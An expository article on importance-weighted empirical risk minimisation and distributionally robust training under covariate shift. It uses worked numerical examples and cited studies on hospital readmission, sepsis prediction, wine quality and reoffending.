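# Importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation: training a model to be accurate in the region where it will be used

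## Training on one distribution and using the model on another

Importance-weighted empirical risk minimisation is a way to train a predictive model on data that do not resemble the cases it will be used on. It gives more weight to training examples whose kind of input is more common in use than in the training data, and less weight to the others. Training then favours accuracy in the region of use, often reducing accuracy elsewhere. Survey statisticians and physicists were already using the same correction around 1950, but the machine-learning literature on it mostly starts from a statistics paper published in 2000.

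A model trained on one hospital's patients can be less accurate at another hospital. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* (Ren, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes models built from the records of four Boston hospitals to predict whether a psychiatric patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The inputs were age, sex, race, length of stay and four diagnoses. The hospitals belong to one health system and share a database, but their patients differ. The mean age at discharge was 34.9 at McLean, a dedicated psychiatric hospital, and 45.7 at Massachusetts General. The researchers scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged patients who were readmitted with the share of readmitted patients the model had flagged. Models averaged 0.661 at the hospital that supplied their training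 data and 0.616 at the others.

### Loss, risk and the two distributions

Suppose McLean supplies the training data and Massachusetts General will use the model. Let x be a patient's inputs, y the outcome and f the model, so that f(x) is its prediction. A *loss* ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the outcome is y; the squared difference is a common choice. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss, the average over all patients from a given distribution. The model therefore has one risk for McLean's patients and another for Massachusetts General's.

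The *source distribution* p is the one the training data came from, here McLean's. The *target distribution* q describes the inputs on which people will use the model. For an input with a few possible values, p(x) is the probability of x. For a continuous input such as age, p(x) is a *density*, and the area under its curve between 40 and 50 is the probability that a patient's age falls in that range. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs where its probability or density is positive. Ren and colleagues included only patients aged 18 to 65, so a 75-year-old is outside the support of all four hospitals' distributions in that study.

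Nobody can compute a risk exactly, because nobody knows the full distribution. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) puts the average over the n training examples in its place,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and chooses the model, out of some class of candidates, for which this average is lowest. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the usual justification. If the examples are independent draws from p, then for any fixed model the average is an unbiased estimate of the risk under p: too high in some samples, too low in others, right on average. As an estimate of the risk under q it is in general biased, and more data from p will not remove the bias. A model that does well on thirty-year-olds and badly on fifty-year-olds can look excellent at McLean however many records McLean has.

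### Covariate shift and what it leaves out

Statisticians call an input a *covariate*. *Covariate shift* occurs when the inputs are distributed differently in use than in training, but the conditional distribution of the output given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. In the hospital case, this would mean that a fifty-year-old with given diagnoses and a given length of stay has the same chance of readmission in either place, but Massachusetts General has more such patients. Amos Storkey gives a cleaner example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk of lung cancer that goes with a given smoking habit.

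Two other kinds of change are easy to confuse with this one. In *label shift* the frequencies of the outcomes change while the cases with a given outcome look as they did before, as when a disease is commoner in one region but has the same symptoms everywhere. In *concept shift* the relation of output to input itself changes, as when a revised treatment protocol alters what becomes of patients with the same features. Weights on inputs repair neither. They can make fifty-year-olds count for more in training, but they cannot alter what happened to the fifty-year-olds in the records. (Label shift may look harmless here, but by Bayes' rule a commoner disease generally makes the same symptoms stronger evidence for it, so P(y | x) moves as well. The remedy in that case is a weight that depends on the label.)

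*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that fails when a second hospital adopts it. The input distributions differ, so the investigators try importance weighting, but accuracy hardly changes. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient yields different readings in each, and a given reading no longer indicates the same risk of sepsis. The right fix is to calibrate the instruments. Butler and colleagues think healthcare data usually shift in several ways at once.

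The Boston study looks like a real instance. Ren and colleagues weighted the training patients to match the receiving hospital, and almost none of the scores improved substantially. One possible reason is that each extra day in hospital went with lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General (an odds ratio of 0.981) but higher odds at Brigham and Women's (1.013). Typical stays were about equally long at the two hospitals, with medians of 6 and 5 days, so a difference in inputs is unlikely to explain the reversal. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the models were poor to begin with, which left little accuracy for the weights to preserve. At three of the four hospitals, the logistic regression had an AUROC of no more than 0.6 even when tested on patients from the hospital where it was trained. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random readmitted patient above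 a random other patient, so guessing would score 0.5.

Differences in inputs are common and often large. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of intensive-care records, two American and one Swiss. For each pair of collections, between 37% and 60% of the 48 time-varying measurements differed clearly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. A neural network trained on one of the American collections reached an AUROC of 0.676 on the Swiss patients, compared with 0.748 for the same kind of network trained on Swiss data. It is hard to tell how much of that gap is due to covariate shift, because clinical protocols and labelling practices can also differ between the sites.

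### The importance-weighting identity

Under covariate shift the risk under q can be written as an average over p, and this is what makes the method possible. Let L(x) be the expected loss of the model f at input x, averaged over the outcomes that occur with that input. Because P(y | x) is the same in training and in use, L(x) is the same function in both. The risk in use is then

R_q(f) = ∫ q(x) L(x) dx.

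Multiply and divide by p(x), which changes nothing wherever p(x) is above zero:

R_q(f) = ∫ p(x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · L(x) dx.

Call the ratio in brackets the *importance weight*, w(x) = q(x)/p(x):

R_q(f) = ∫ p(x) w(x) L(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an expectation over the source distribution, so

E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_p[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)].

The expected loss in use equals the expected *weighted* loss in training. *Importance-weighted ERM* therefore chooses the model with the lowest value of

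(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

which, for any fixed model, is an unbiased estimate of the risk under q even though every example in it came from p.

We can check this with an example in which 90% of the training patients are under 40 and 10% are 40 or over, while the receiving hospital's patients are split evenly between the two groups. The weight is 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for younger patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older patients. Two candidate models have the following invented average losses.

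| | Loss, under 40 | Loss, 40 and over | Average in training | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Ordinary ERM picks model A, which is worse for the receiving hospital. The weighted training average for A is 0.9 × 5/9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.60 = 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, which equals its average in use. The same sum for B is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, so weighted ERM picks B. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking of the models, so weights of 1 and 9 would lead to the same choice as 5/9 and 5.

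In a training set of 100 patients with exactly 90 younger and 10 older, the weights add up to 50 for each group. A real sample might happen to contain only 7 older patients, whose weights then add up to 35, against about 52 for the younger ones. "Unbiased" describes the average over many possible samples, and large weights amplify the effect of chance in any single sample.

The derivation used two conditions, which *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) states explicitly. First, the relation of output to input must be the same in training and in use; otherwise L(x) would differ between p and q. Second, the support of the source distribution must cover the support of the target distribution. If the model is used on a kind of patient for which p(x) = 0, the ratio is undefined there, and reweighting the existing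 examples cannot make up for the missing ones. Inputs that occur in training but never in use cause no problem, because they get weight zero.

Shai Ben-David, in the comments that close the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, objects that the shared-relation condition means very little by itself. If every training example has the label 1 and every example in use has the label 0, one fixed labelling rule can produce both, provided the two sets of inputs do not overlap. The case then counts as covariate shift, but nothing learned from the training set helps with the other. Taken literally, the example breaks the coverage condition, but Ben-David's objection still holds. When the space of possible inputs is much larger than the sample, the same input will almost never appear in both sets, so the data alone can hardly show whether the relation held. The assumption is only meaningful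 together with some restriction on the relation, for instance that a straight line comes close to it.

### Well-specified and misspecified models

The reason to correct for covariate shift is that the class of candidate models may not contain the true relation. The need for a correction is not obvious, as Storkey stresses. If the risk that goes with a given smoking habit is the same before and after the ban, the best prediction for a given smoker is also the same, however many smokers there are.

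A model class is *well-specified* if it contains an exact description of the true relation, and *misspecified* if it does not. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, give the standard illustration of misspecification, a quadratic truth and a class of straight lines. No line fits the whole curve, so the weights determine where the fitted line is most accurate. For a numerical example, suppose that y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the inputs in use are spread evenly from 1 to 2. The source density is 1/2 throughout its range and the target density is 1 throughout its own, so the weight is 2 for inputs above 1 and zero below. With squared loss and plenty of data, ordinary ERM fits the line y = 2x − 2/3 and weighted ERM fits y = 3x − 13/6. Between 1 and 2, the mean squared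 error is about 0.089 for the ordinary line and about 0.0056 for the weighted line, a sixteenth as much.

If the class also includes quadratics, both procedures find y = x², which is right everywhere. Shimodaira's results on when weighting helps depend on whether the class contains the true function. Storkey concludes that the gain from weighting is computational rather than fundamental, because weighting lets a simple model stand in for a richer one in the region where it will be used. That seems fair, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds, since a richer model needs more data to fit and people often have reasons to keep a model simple. Flexible models can be misspecified too. Gogolashvili and colleagues mention the case of a class of smooth functions when the true relation is not smooth.

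### Where the method came from

The identity is older than machine learning. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found it in a June 1949 report by Herman Kahn, one of a group of scientists working out how thick shields weaken neutron and gamma radiation. They estimated the answer by simulating random particles, and it helped to force the particles into the regions that contributed most to the result and then correct for this. Kahn's formula is the identity above, with any function of interest in place of the loss. The method was first called "quota sampling" and became *importance sampling* within about a year. Kahn could choose a sampling distribution that suited the problem, but someone with a fixed set of hospital records cannot, which is a large part of why the same formula is harder to use in machine learning.

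Survey statisticians had separately developed a similar method. Andral quotes a 1950 footnote reporting a remark by the statistician W. Edwards Deming that sampling experts in the social sciences had known the method in various forms for many years. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave it a general form for samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be picked than others. Their estimator of a population total divides each sampled value by that member's probability of selection, so a household with a one-in-fifty chance of selection represents fifty households. If the target is the whole population and a person with features x enters the training data with probability π(x), then p(x) is proportional to q(x)π(x), and the importance weight w(x) is proportional to 1/π(x).

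*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) brought the weights into the fitting of predictive models. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed outcome, and the paper equates the weighted version with a method from sample surveys. Later work treats the paper as the origin of the field; *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) credits it with first establishing importance weighting as a consistent remedy for covariate shift. Shimodaira himself said in the 2009 volume that he thought of the term "covariate shift" because he needed a title, and that the weighting was not a main contribution of the paper, which was more concerned with improving predictions by altering the weights.

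## Choosing the target region and the error to minimise there

The formulas above take the target distribution q as given. In practice, somebody has to choose q and decide which kind of error to minimise under it. A model can have a low average error in the target region and still be badly wrong about some inputs there.

### What a straight line gives up

In this example the curve is again y = x², but the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the target region runs from 0.8 to 1. The candidate models are straight lines, the loss is squared error, and there is plenty of data and no noise. Ordinary ERM fits the line x − 1/6. The gap between the curve and the line is x² − x + 1/6, which is largest at x = 0 and x = 1, where it is about 0.167. The worst error in the target region is therefore as large as the worst error outside it.

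Now let the target distribution be uniform on [0.8, 1]. Its density there is 5 and the source density is 1, so the importance weight is 5 inside the region and zero outside. To find the weighted line, write x = 0.9 + t, with t between −0.1 and 0.1. Then x² = 0.81 + 1.8t + t². A straight line can match the first two terms, and the best linear approximation to t² in this region is its average, 0.0033. This gives the line 1.8x − 0.807, whose error, t² − 0.0033, never exceeds 0.0067 in the target region. But at x = 0, t is −0.9 and the error is 0.807.

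A compromise is a target distribution that takes 90% of its inputs from the region and 10% from the whole interval. The weights are then 4.6 inside the region and 0.1 outside.

| Target distribution | Fitted line | Worst error in [0.8, 1] | Worst error outside | Mean squared error in [0.8, 1] | Mean squared error over [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval (no weighting) | x − 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.0085 | 0.0056 |
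| 90% region, 10% whole interval | 1.205x − 0.271 | 0.066 | 0.271 | 0.0012 | 0.0091 |
| Region only | 1.8x − 0.807 | 0.0067 | 0.807 | 0.000009 | 0.116 |

Weighting only the target region makes the worst error there 25 times smaller and the worst error outside it nearly five times larger. A line cannot minimise both errors because it has a single slope, while the curve's slope runs from 1.6 to 2 in the target region and averages 1 over the whole interval.

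The conflict disappears once the class includes quadratics, because y = x² is then the best choice under any weights. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) make the same point in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, where they note that a model with zero loss on every training example minimises both the average loss and the largest loss. They add that approximate solutions to the two problems can still differ a great deal, which matters because training often stops short of the exact minimum. No model reaches zero loss when outcomes are noisy, but training for accuracy in the target region still doesn't reduce accuracy elsewhere if one model in the class is the best available at every input.

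### Four kinds of error

"Low error in the target region" can mean several things. As before, L(x) is the model's expected loss at input x. The table gives four objectives and their values for the unweighted line x − 1/6 on the region [0.8, 1], using absolute error as the loss.

| Objective | Formula | Value for the line x − 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Target average | E_q[L(x)] | 0.080 |
| Worst group | max over groups g of E_g[L(x)] | 0.120, if the groups are the two halves of the region |
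| Worst subpopulation | max of E_Q[L(x)] over every subpopulation Q that makes up at least a share α₀ of q | 0.157, if α₀ = 10% |
| Largest error | max of L(x) over all x in the region | 0.167 |

To use the worst-group error, the user has to name the groups in advance and know which group each training example belongs to. Minimising this error is usually called *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. (DRO in general chooses the model whose worst expected loss over a set of possible distributions is lowest.) *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes group DRO as a search over weighted combinations of the groups that emphasises those with higher loss. The worst combination is always a single group, because an average of several groups' losses cannot exceed the largest of them. If the worst-group error is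 low, the error on any future mix of the same groups is therefore low too. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group DRO to patients grouped by which medical tests their doctors ordered. The share of patients in each group reflects clinical practice when the data were collected, and that practice may change.

Defining the worst-subpopulation error requires only a minimum subpopulation size α₀, given as a fraction of the target population, and no list of groups. When α₀ = 1, it equals the average error over the target population, and as α₀ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the largest error in that population.

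Importance weighting minimises only the target average. The user fixes the weights before training, but the other three objectives need weights that depend on where the model's errors occur, so reaching them generally takes repeated reweighting. The line that minimises the largest error on [0.8, 1] is 1.8x − 0.805, with an error of 0.005, only slightly below the weighted line's 0.0067. The choice of region matters far more than the choice of objective in this example, because the line that minimises the largest error over all of [0, 1], x − 1/8, is still off by 0.125 at x = 1. The objective matters more when a small part of the target region is much harder to predict than the rest.

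Minimising the largest error gives the strongest guarantee but is the most sensitive to outliers. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler consider a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If the largest training loss is below 1, the model labels every training example correctly, whereas an average below 1 guarantees only that it labels at least one correctly. They also note that a single outlier, such as a mislabelled example, can make the model with the lowest maximum loss meaningless. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) shows both effects on small artificial datasets. Minimising the maximum worked very well when a line could separate the classes, but was very sensitive to outliers. Minimising the average was more robust, but could misclassify examples close to the boundary between the classes, especially when one class was much rarer. Averaging only the k largest losses lies between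 the two, and on a finite sample it is close to the worst-subpopulation error.

### What a low average says about large errors

Suppose the average loss over the target distribution is ε, and losses are never negative. If a share s of the inputs have a loss of at least t, those inputs alone contribute at least s × t to the average, so s can be no more than ε/t. This is *Markov's inequality*:

P_q(L(x) ≥ t) ≤ ε / t.

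With an average absolute error of 0.01, at most 10% of inputs in use can have an error of 0.1 or more, and at most 1% can have an error of 1 or more. By the same argument, if the average loss over the target distribution is ε, a subpopulation that makes up a share α of it has an average loss of at most ε/α, so a group with 5% of the inputs could have an average error of 0.2. Ordinary ERM can therefore leave a large error in the target region, since a region that holds 5% of the training inputs can have twenty times the average training loss.

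The inequality does not limit the error at any single input. A model that is exactly right on 99.9% of inputs and off by 10 on the rest also has an average error of 0.01. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, such as that the error changes only gradually from one input to the next. In smooth cases the inequality is very loose. For the line x − 1/6 on [0.8, 1], where the average error is 0.08, it allows up to half of the inputs to have an error of 0.16 or more, but only about 3% do.

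### The worst subpopulation of a given size

A company may know that its model will serve some groups badly without knowing which groups, or may be unable to record them. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask applicants about race. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, deal with this case. They suppose that the training inputs come from a mixture

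P_X = α Q₀ + (1 − α) Q₁,

where Q₀ is a minority that the model must serve well. Neither Q₀ nor its share α is known. The user supplies only a lower bound α₀ on the share, and training minimises the average loss on the worst Q₀ that fits this description. The relation of output to input is the same throughout, so each possible Q₀ is a covariate shift. In an earlier version the authors called the problem *mixture covariate shift*.

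The link with importance weighting is direct. If Q₀ makes up at least a share α₀ of the training population, its density can nowhere exceed 1/α₀ times the source density. The worst-subpopulation risk is therefore the largest value of E_p[w(x) L(x)] over all weights that lie between 0 and 1/α₀ and average 1. The worst weights put 1/α₀ on the inputs with the highest expected loss and zero on the others. With α₀ = 0.1, the hardest tenth of the inputs gets weight 10. An equivalent formula,

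min over η of { η + (1/α₀) E_p[max(L(x) − η, 0)] },

is easier to minimise. The best η is the threshold that a share α₀ of the inputs exceed, and the expression then equals their average loss. In finance the same quantity is the *conditional value-at-risk*, a measure of how bad the worst outcomes are.

L(x) is an expected loss, which is hard to estimate because most datasets contain only one outcome for each input. Many earlier methods avoid this difficulty by looking for the worst set of individual examples. Duchi and colleagues call this approach *joint* DRO and their own version *marginal* DRO. They show the difference on artificial data in which 85% of the inputs are positive and have very noisy outcomes, while 15% are negative and have no noise. The outcome is |x| plus the noise, and the model is a line through the origin. A slope of 1 is ideal for the majority, and gives an average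 absolute error of 0.80 there and 1 in the minority. However, the noise causes most of the largest individual errors to fall in the majority. Joint DRO's worst case therefore consists largely of these examples, even though no model could predict their noise.

When several people have labelled the same input, averaging their labels removes much of the noise. Without repeated labels, Duchi and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses, and smooth the losses over neighbouring examples before looking for the worst ones. A smoothness constant controls the amount of smoothing. The method is ordinary ERM when the constant is zero and approaches joint DRO as the constant grows without limit.

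The guarantee for this method is weak when there are many input variables. In the most favourable setting, its error term shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of input variables, so with ten variables, halving the error term takes about 2,000 times as much data. The method did better in simulations than this guarantee suggests. Even with 50 variables, it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of inputs than both ERM and joint DRO once there were more than 1,000 examples. Overestimating the minority's size also did little harm. Training assumed a share of 30% when the true share was 15%, but for every subpopulation size tested, the loss stayed within 1.2 times that of a model fitted with knowledge of the two groups.

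Duchi and colleagues then tried three real datasets:

- **Word similarity.** Thirteen people had rated how similar the words in each pair were, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the models learned from 1,989 individual ratings. All methods had a low average error. ERM was close to guessing on about 5% of the test set; joint DRO cut the error there by nearly half, and marginal DRO cut it further.
- **Wine.** The models learned to predict quality scores from the chemistry of 1,500 red wines, and the test was on white wines. Marginal DRO beat both alternatives, on the white wines as a whole and on their worst subgroups. White wines are not a subpopulation of red ones, so the theory does not promise this.
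- **Reoffending.** The task was to predict whether people convicted of crimes would offend again. For each of seven ways of splitting the people in two, such as women and men, the measure was the error rate in the worse-served part. It was about 38% for ERM on six of the splits and 44.6% on the split between young and other offenders. Marginal DRO lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on the six, but not on the one where it was highest. Joint DRO raised it by 4 to 11 points on all seven.

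The reoffending result also depends on the smoothness constant, which was very small (0.001). Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong also report results for larger values in the earlier version, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*. At 50 and 100 the method did worse than ERM on every split, while at 10 it helped young offenders by 2.2 points and did little for most of the others. The models in all three experiments were simple, mostly linear, so they could not fit everything but could trade accuracy on some subpopulations for accuracy on others. The word-similarity result is the most convincing because the repeated ratings allowed an almost direct measurement of the worst-subpopulation error.

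### Regret, when some regions are noisier than others

Averaging out the noise at each input still leaves a problem for any worst-case objective. Some regions may be harder to predict than others for every possible model, and the worst expected loss may then be in a region where nothing can reduce it. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose subtracting the unavoidable part. The *regret* of a model f on a distribution P is its risk minus the lowest risk that any candidate model reaches on P:

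Regret_P(f) = R_P(f) − min over f′ of R_P(f′).

*Minimax regret* training chooses the model whose largest regret, over all the target distributions under consideration, is as small as possible.

Their example is an outcome that equals 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, where μ could be anything from 1/2 to 1. The model has to predict one number f whatever μ is, with squared loss. Its risk is (f − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The first term is the regret. The second is noise, which is the same for every f and greatest at μ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Minimising the worst risk leads to f = 1/2, which is the best prediction when μ = 1/2 but has a regret of 1/4 when μ = 1, where a perfect prediction was possible. Minimising the worst regret leads to f = 3/4, with a regret of at most 1/16. This raises the worst risk from 1/4 to 5/16, so the worst regret falls by three times as much as the worst risk rises.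 *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. There, the regret method improved regret by much more than it reduced worst-case profit.

If the lowest achievable risk is the same in every region, regret and risk differ by a constant, so both criteria pick the same model. Using regret instead of risk therefore matters only when the noise varies from region to region.

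Regret can also be misleading. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two possible target distributions (their small quantity ε is 0.01 here).

| | Risk on P₁ | Risk on P₂ | Worst risk | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks model 2, which is better than model 3 by 0.01 on P₁ but worse by 0.5 on P₂. Model 3 is arguably the right choice, as Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge. Minimax regret picks model 2 because it measures regret on P₁ against model 1, which is perfect there but useless on P₂, and no acceptable model comes near it on P₁. Something similar can happen in practice when a model is fitted to one small region and overfits it.

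Regret also takes more computation, because the lowest achievable risk is unknown and one has to train a separate model for every candidate target distribution to estimate it. In Agarwal and Zhang's method, the computing time grows in proportion to the number of candidates and with the square of the number of training examples, n. The method's guarantee requires bounded importance weights, and it weakens as the bound rises and, more slowly, as candidates are added. But for squared loss and a suitable class of models, the sampling error in the regret can shrink like 1/n, whereas the worst risk of the DRO model can approach its best value no faster than 1/√n.

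Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, weaken the objection about computation, at least for linear regression. They assume the target differs from the source by a small displacement of the data instead of a reweighting. When the model predicts a single output, minimising the worst risk achieves the best possible rate of regret. With many inputs and many outputs, its regret can exceed that rate by a factor that grows with their number, and ordinary ERM can have unlimited regret. Minimax regret achieves the best rate, and they found a convex form of the problem that standard solvers can handle. Ordinary least squares with a penalty on the largest singular value of the coefficient matrix achieves the same rate and is simpler.

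There is less evidence from real data. In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) predicted how long a transplanted kidney would last, using 41,799 patients from 100 US transplant centres and treating each centre as a named group. On the original data, ERM, worst-group risk, worst-group regret and a fourth method all had similar worst regrets, though ERM's was slightly lower. The methods differed more when the researchers altered one centre's data. Adding noise to its outcomes made the worst-group-risk method deteriorate fastest, and changing how its outcomes depended on the inputs made ERM considerably worse. The regret method did about as well as the best alternative, or better, throughout. Minimax regret therefore seems to protect against a problem that was not serious in these centres' original data.

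A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model still needs to know its risk, because zero regret in a group of patients means only that no other candidate would have done better there. The predictions may still be too poor to use.

### When future use is uncertain

If a sample of future inputs or a good forecast of their mix is available, the natural choice is to use it as q and minimise the target average. If there are a few distinct possibilities, such as three hospitals that might adopt the model, one can treat each as a named group. When nobody can list the possibilities, a reasonable fallback is to minimise the error on the worst subpopulation above a minimum size, provided the future inputs will resemble some sizeable part of the training data. Protecting every such subpopulation can be too cautious. Duchi and colleagues suggest limiting the shift to variables that are likely to change,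 such as the country where a photograph was taken, and keeping the distribution of everything else within each country fixed.

Often only the boundary of the region is uncertain, and then it makes sense to widen the region slightly. In the line-fitting example, the worst error inside the region grows with the square of its width. Extending the region from [0.8, 1] to [0.6, 1] therefore raises the worst error from 0.0067 to 0.027, still far below the unweighted line's 0.167. The error at x = 0 improves only from 0.807 to 0.627.

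Mixing some of the source distribution into the target protects against a different mistake, that of being wrong about the region altogether. Let the new target be (1 − λ)q + λp, where λ is the share taken from the source. Dividing by p gives the new weights, (1 − λ)w(x) + λ, so no training example has a weight below λ. The quantity to minimise becomes

(1 − λ) R_q(f) + λ R_p(f).

Let f_λ be the model that minimises this and f_p the one that ordinary ERM would choose with unlimited data. The sum for f_λ cannot be higher than the sum for f_p, and rearranging gives

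R_p(f_λ) − R_p(f_p) ≤ [(1 − λ)/λ] × [R_q(f_p) − R_q(f_λ)].

The left side is the increase in error over the source distribution, and the last bracket is the decrease in error on the target. With λ = 0.1, the increase can be at most nine times the decrease. With λ = 0 there is no limit, so training can make the model worse elsewhere by any amount for the slightest improvement in the region.

Switching from the unweighted line to the mixed line lowers the mean squared error in the target region by about 0.007 and raises it over the whole interval by less than 0.004. Switching from the mixed line to the region-only line lowers the error in the region by a further 0.0012 but raises it over the whole interval by 0.107, about ninety times the reduction in the region.

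That may still be the right step to take. If the model will never see an input below 0.8, the damage has no effect, and mixing makes the line's worst error in the region ten times larger with no benefit. Even a share of 1% would raise that worst error from 0.0067 to 0.034, while the error at x = 0 would fall only to 0.551. Mixing also increases the error just outside the region. At x = 0.7 the region-only line is off by 0.037 and the mixed line by 0.083, because the mixed line gives up accuracy there to reduce its error near zero.

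A sensible starting value for λ is the share of future inputs expected to resemble the training data as a whole. If that forecast is right, the mixture is the true target distribution. A larger λ is a precaution, worthwhile when an error outside the region would be serious or when using the model may itself move the region. The limit applies to the average over the source distribution, so by Markov's inequality a small group within it can still have a much higher error than the average.

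## Deciding whether to weight, and how strongly

The target distribution q determines the importance weights q(x)/p(x), but using them at full strength does not always give the most accurate model under q. Full weighting removes the bias from training on the wrong mix of inputs, but it also makes the fit noisier because a smaller part of the sample determines it. It can therefore reduce accuracy when there is no bias to remove, or when the added noise does more harm than the bias did.

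### Why a well-specified model does not need weights

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) deals with maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. If the model class contains the true relation, the unweighted fit converges to that relation and is asymptotically more precise than any weighted fit. If the class is misspecified, the unweighted fit converges to the best model for the source distribution, and in general only the fully weighted fit converges to the best model for the target.

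Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, argues that in the well-specified case the true relation is the best choice whatever the weights. At any input x, a candidate model's expected loss exceeds that of the true relation by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between their predicted distributions, a measure of difference that is never negative.

Weights still affect the precision of the fit. Suppose the curve is again y = x², with training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a target region from 0.8 to 1, but the outcomes now include noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. Full weighting is equivalent to discarding the four-fifths of the examples below 0.8. The table gives large-sample approximations of the mean squared distance between the fitted curve and x² in the target region.

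| Fit | Error from the wrong shape | Error from noise | Total, n = 100 | Total, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, unweighted | 0.0085 | 3.0 σ²/n | 0.016 | 0.0093 |
| Line, weighted | 0.000009 | 10 σ²/n | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Quadratic, unweighted | 0 | 4.5 σ²/n | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
| Quadratic, weighted | 0 | 15 σ²/n | 0.038 | 0.0038 |

The weighted and unweighted quadratic fits both converge to x², but weighting more than triples the error with finite data. For the line, weighting increases the error with 100 examples, makes no difference at about 200, and cuts the error to roughly a quarter with 1,000. The unweighted quadratic has a lower error than either line with both 100 and 1,000 examples, so adding the missing term helps more than weighting, if somebody knows which term is missing.

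Shimodaira found that the best weights for samples of moderate size lie between uniform weights and full importance weights. Shimodaira's method selects them using an information criterion, which estimates the expected loss and corrects for the model having been fitted to the same data.

### What newer theory adds

Shimodaira compared the unweighted fit only with other weightings, and only in the limit of unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both restrictions. They proved that, for a well-specified model with a fixed number of parameters and enough data, no method of learning from the source sample can improve on the worst-case error of unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The excess risk on the target is of the order of

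Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

Here I_S and I_T are the *Fisher information* matrices for source and target inputs, which measure how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_S gives the variance of the estimated parameters, and I_T converts that variance into loss on the target. For the unweighted quadratic above, this trace is the 4.5 in the table. The corresponding quantity for weighted likelihood is 15, and Ge and colleagues show that it is never smaller than the unweighted one when the model is well specified.

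Their theorem allows an unbounded density ratio, but it requires the loss to have a single minimum (though they relax this in one example) and the sample to exceed a threshold. In linear regression with d inputs and a large shift in the mean, the threshold grows like d³. The results for misspecified models are weaker. Ge and colleagues show that unweighted likelihood can converge to the wrong model, and they bound the error of weighted likelihood when the weights are bounded. Their proof that weighting is optimal covers only certain carefully constructed cases.

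Ge and colleagues also argue that today's large models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. Whether the approximation is good enough to make weighting unnecessary depends on the sample size. In the example above, the unweighted line is never off by more than 0.167, a third of the noise's standard deviation, yet with 1,000 examples weighting still removed nearly three-quarters of the error.

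Gogolashvili and colleagues studied *kernel ridge regression*, a more flexible method. It predicts with a sum of similarity functions (*kernels*) centred on the training inputs, and it penalises complicated functions, with the choice of kernel determining which functions count as complicated. The researchers showed that the fit converges to the function in the class that is closest to the true relation, where the weights determine what "closest" means. If the class contains the true relation, every reasonable set of weights leads to the same function. Otherwise, the wrong weights leave an error that more data cannot remove.

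Their simulations used a kernel whose function class can approximate practically any curve. The unweighted fit was slightly better when the true curve was smooth, but the weighted fit was clearly better when the curve was nearly a step. Such a class could fit even a step with unlimited data, but with a limited sample the penalty keeps the fitted curve too smooth, so the method behaves like a misspecified one. Weighting can therefore help even when the function class is flexible enough to approximate the true curve.

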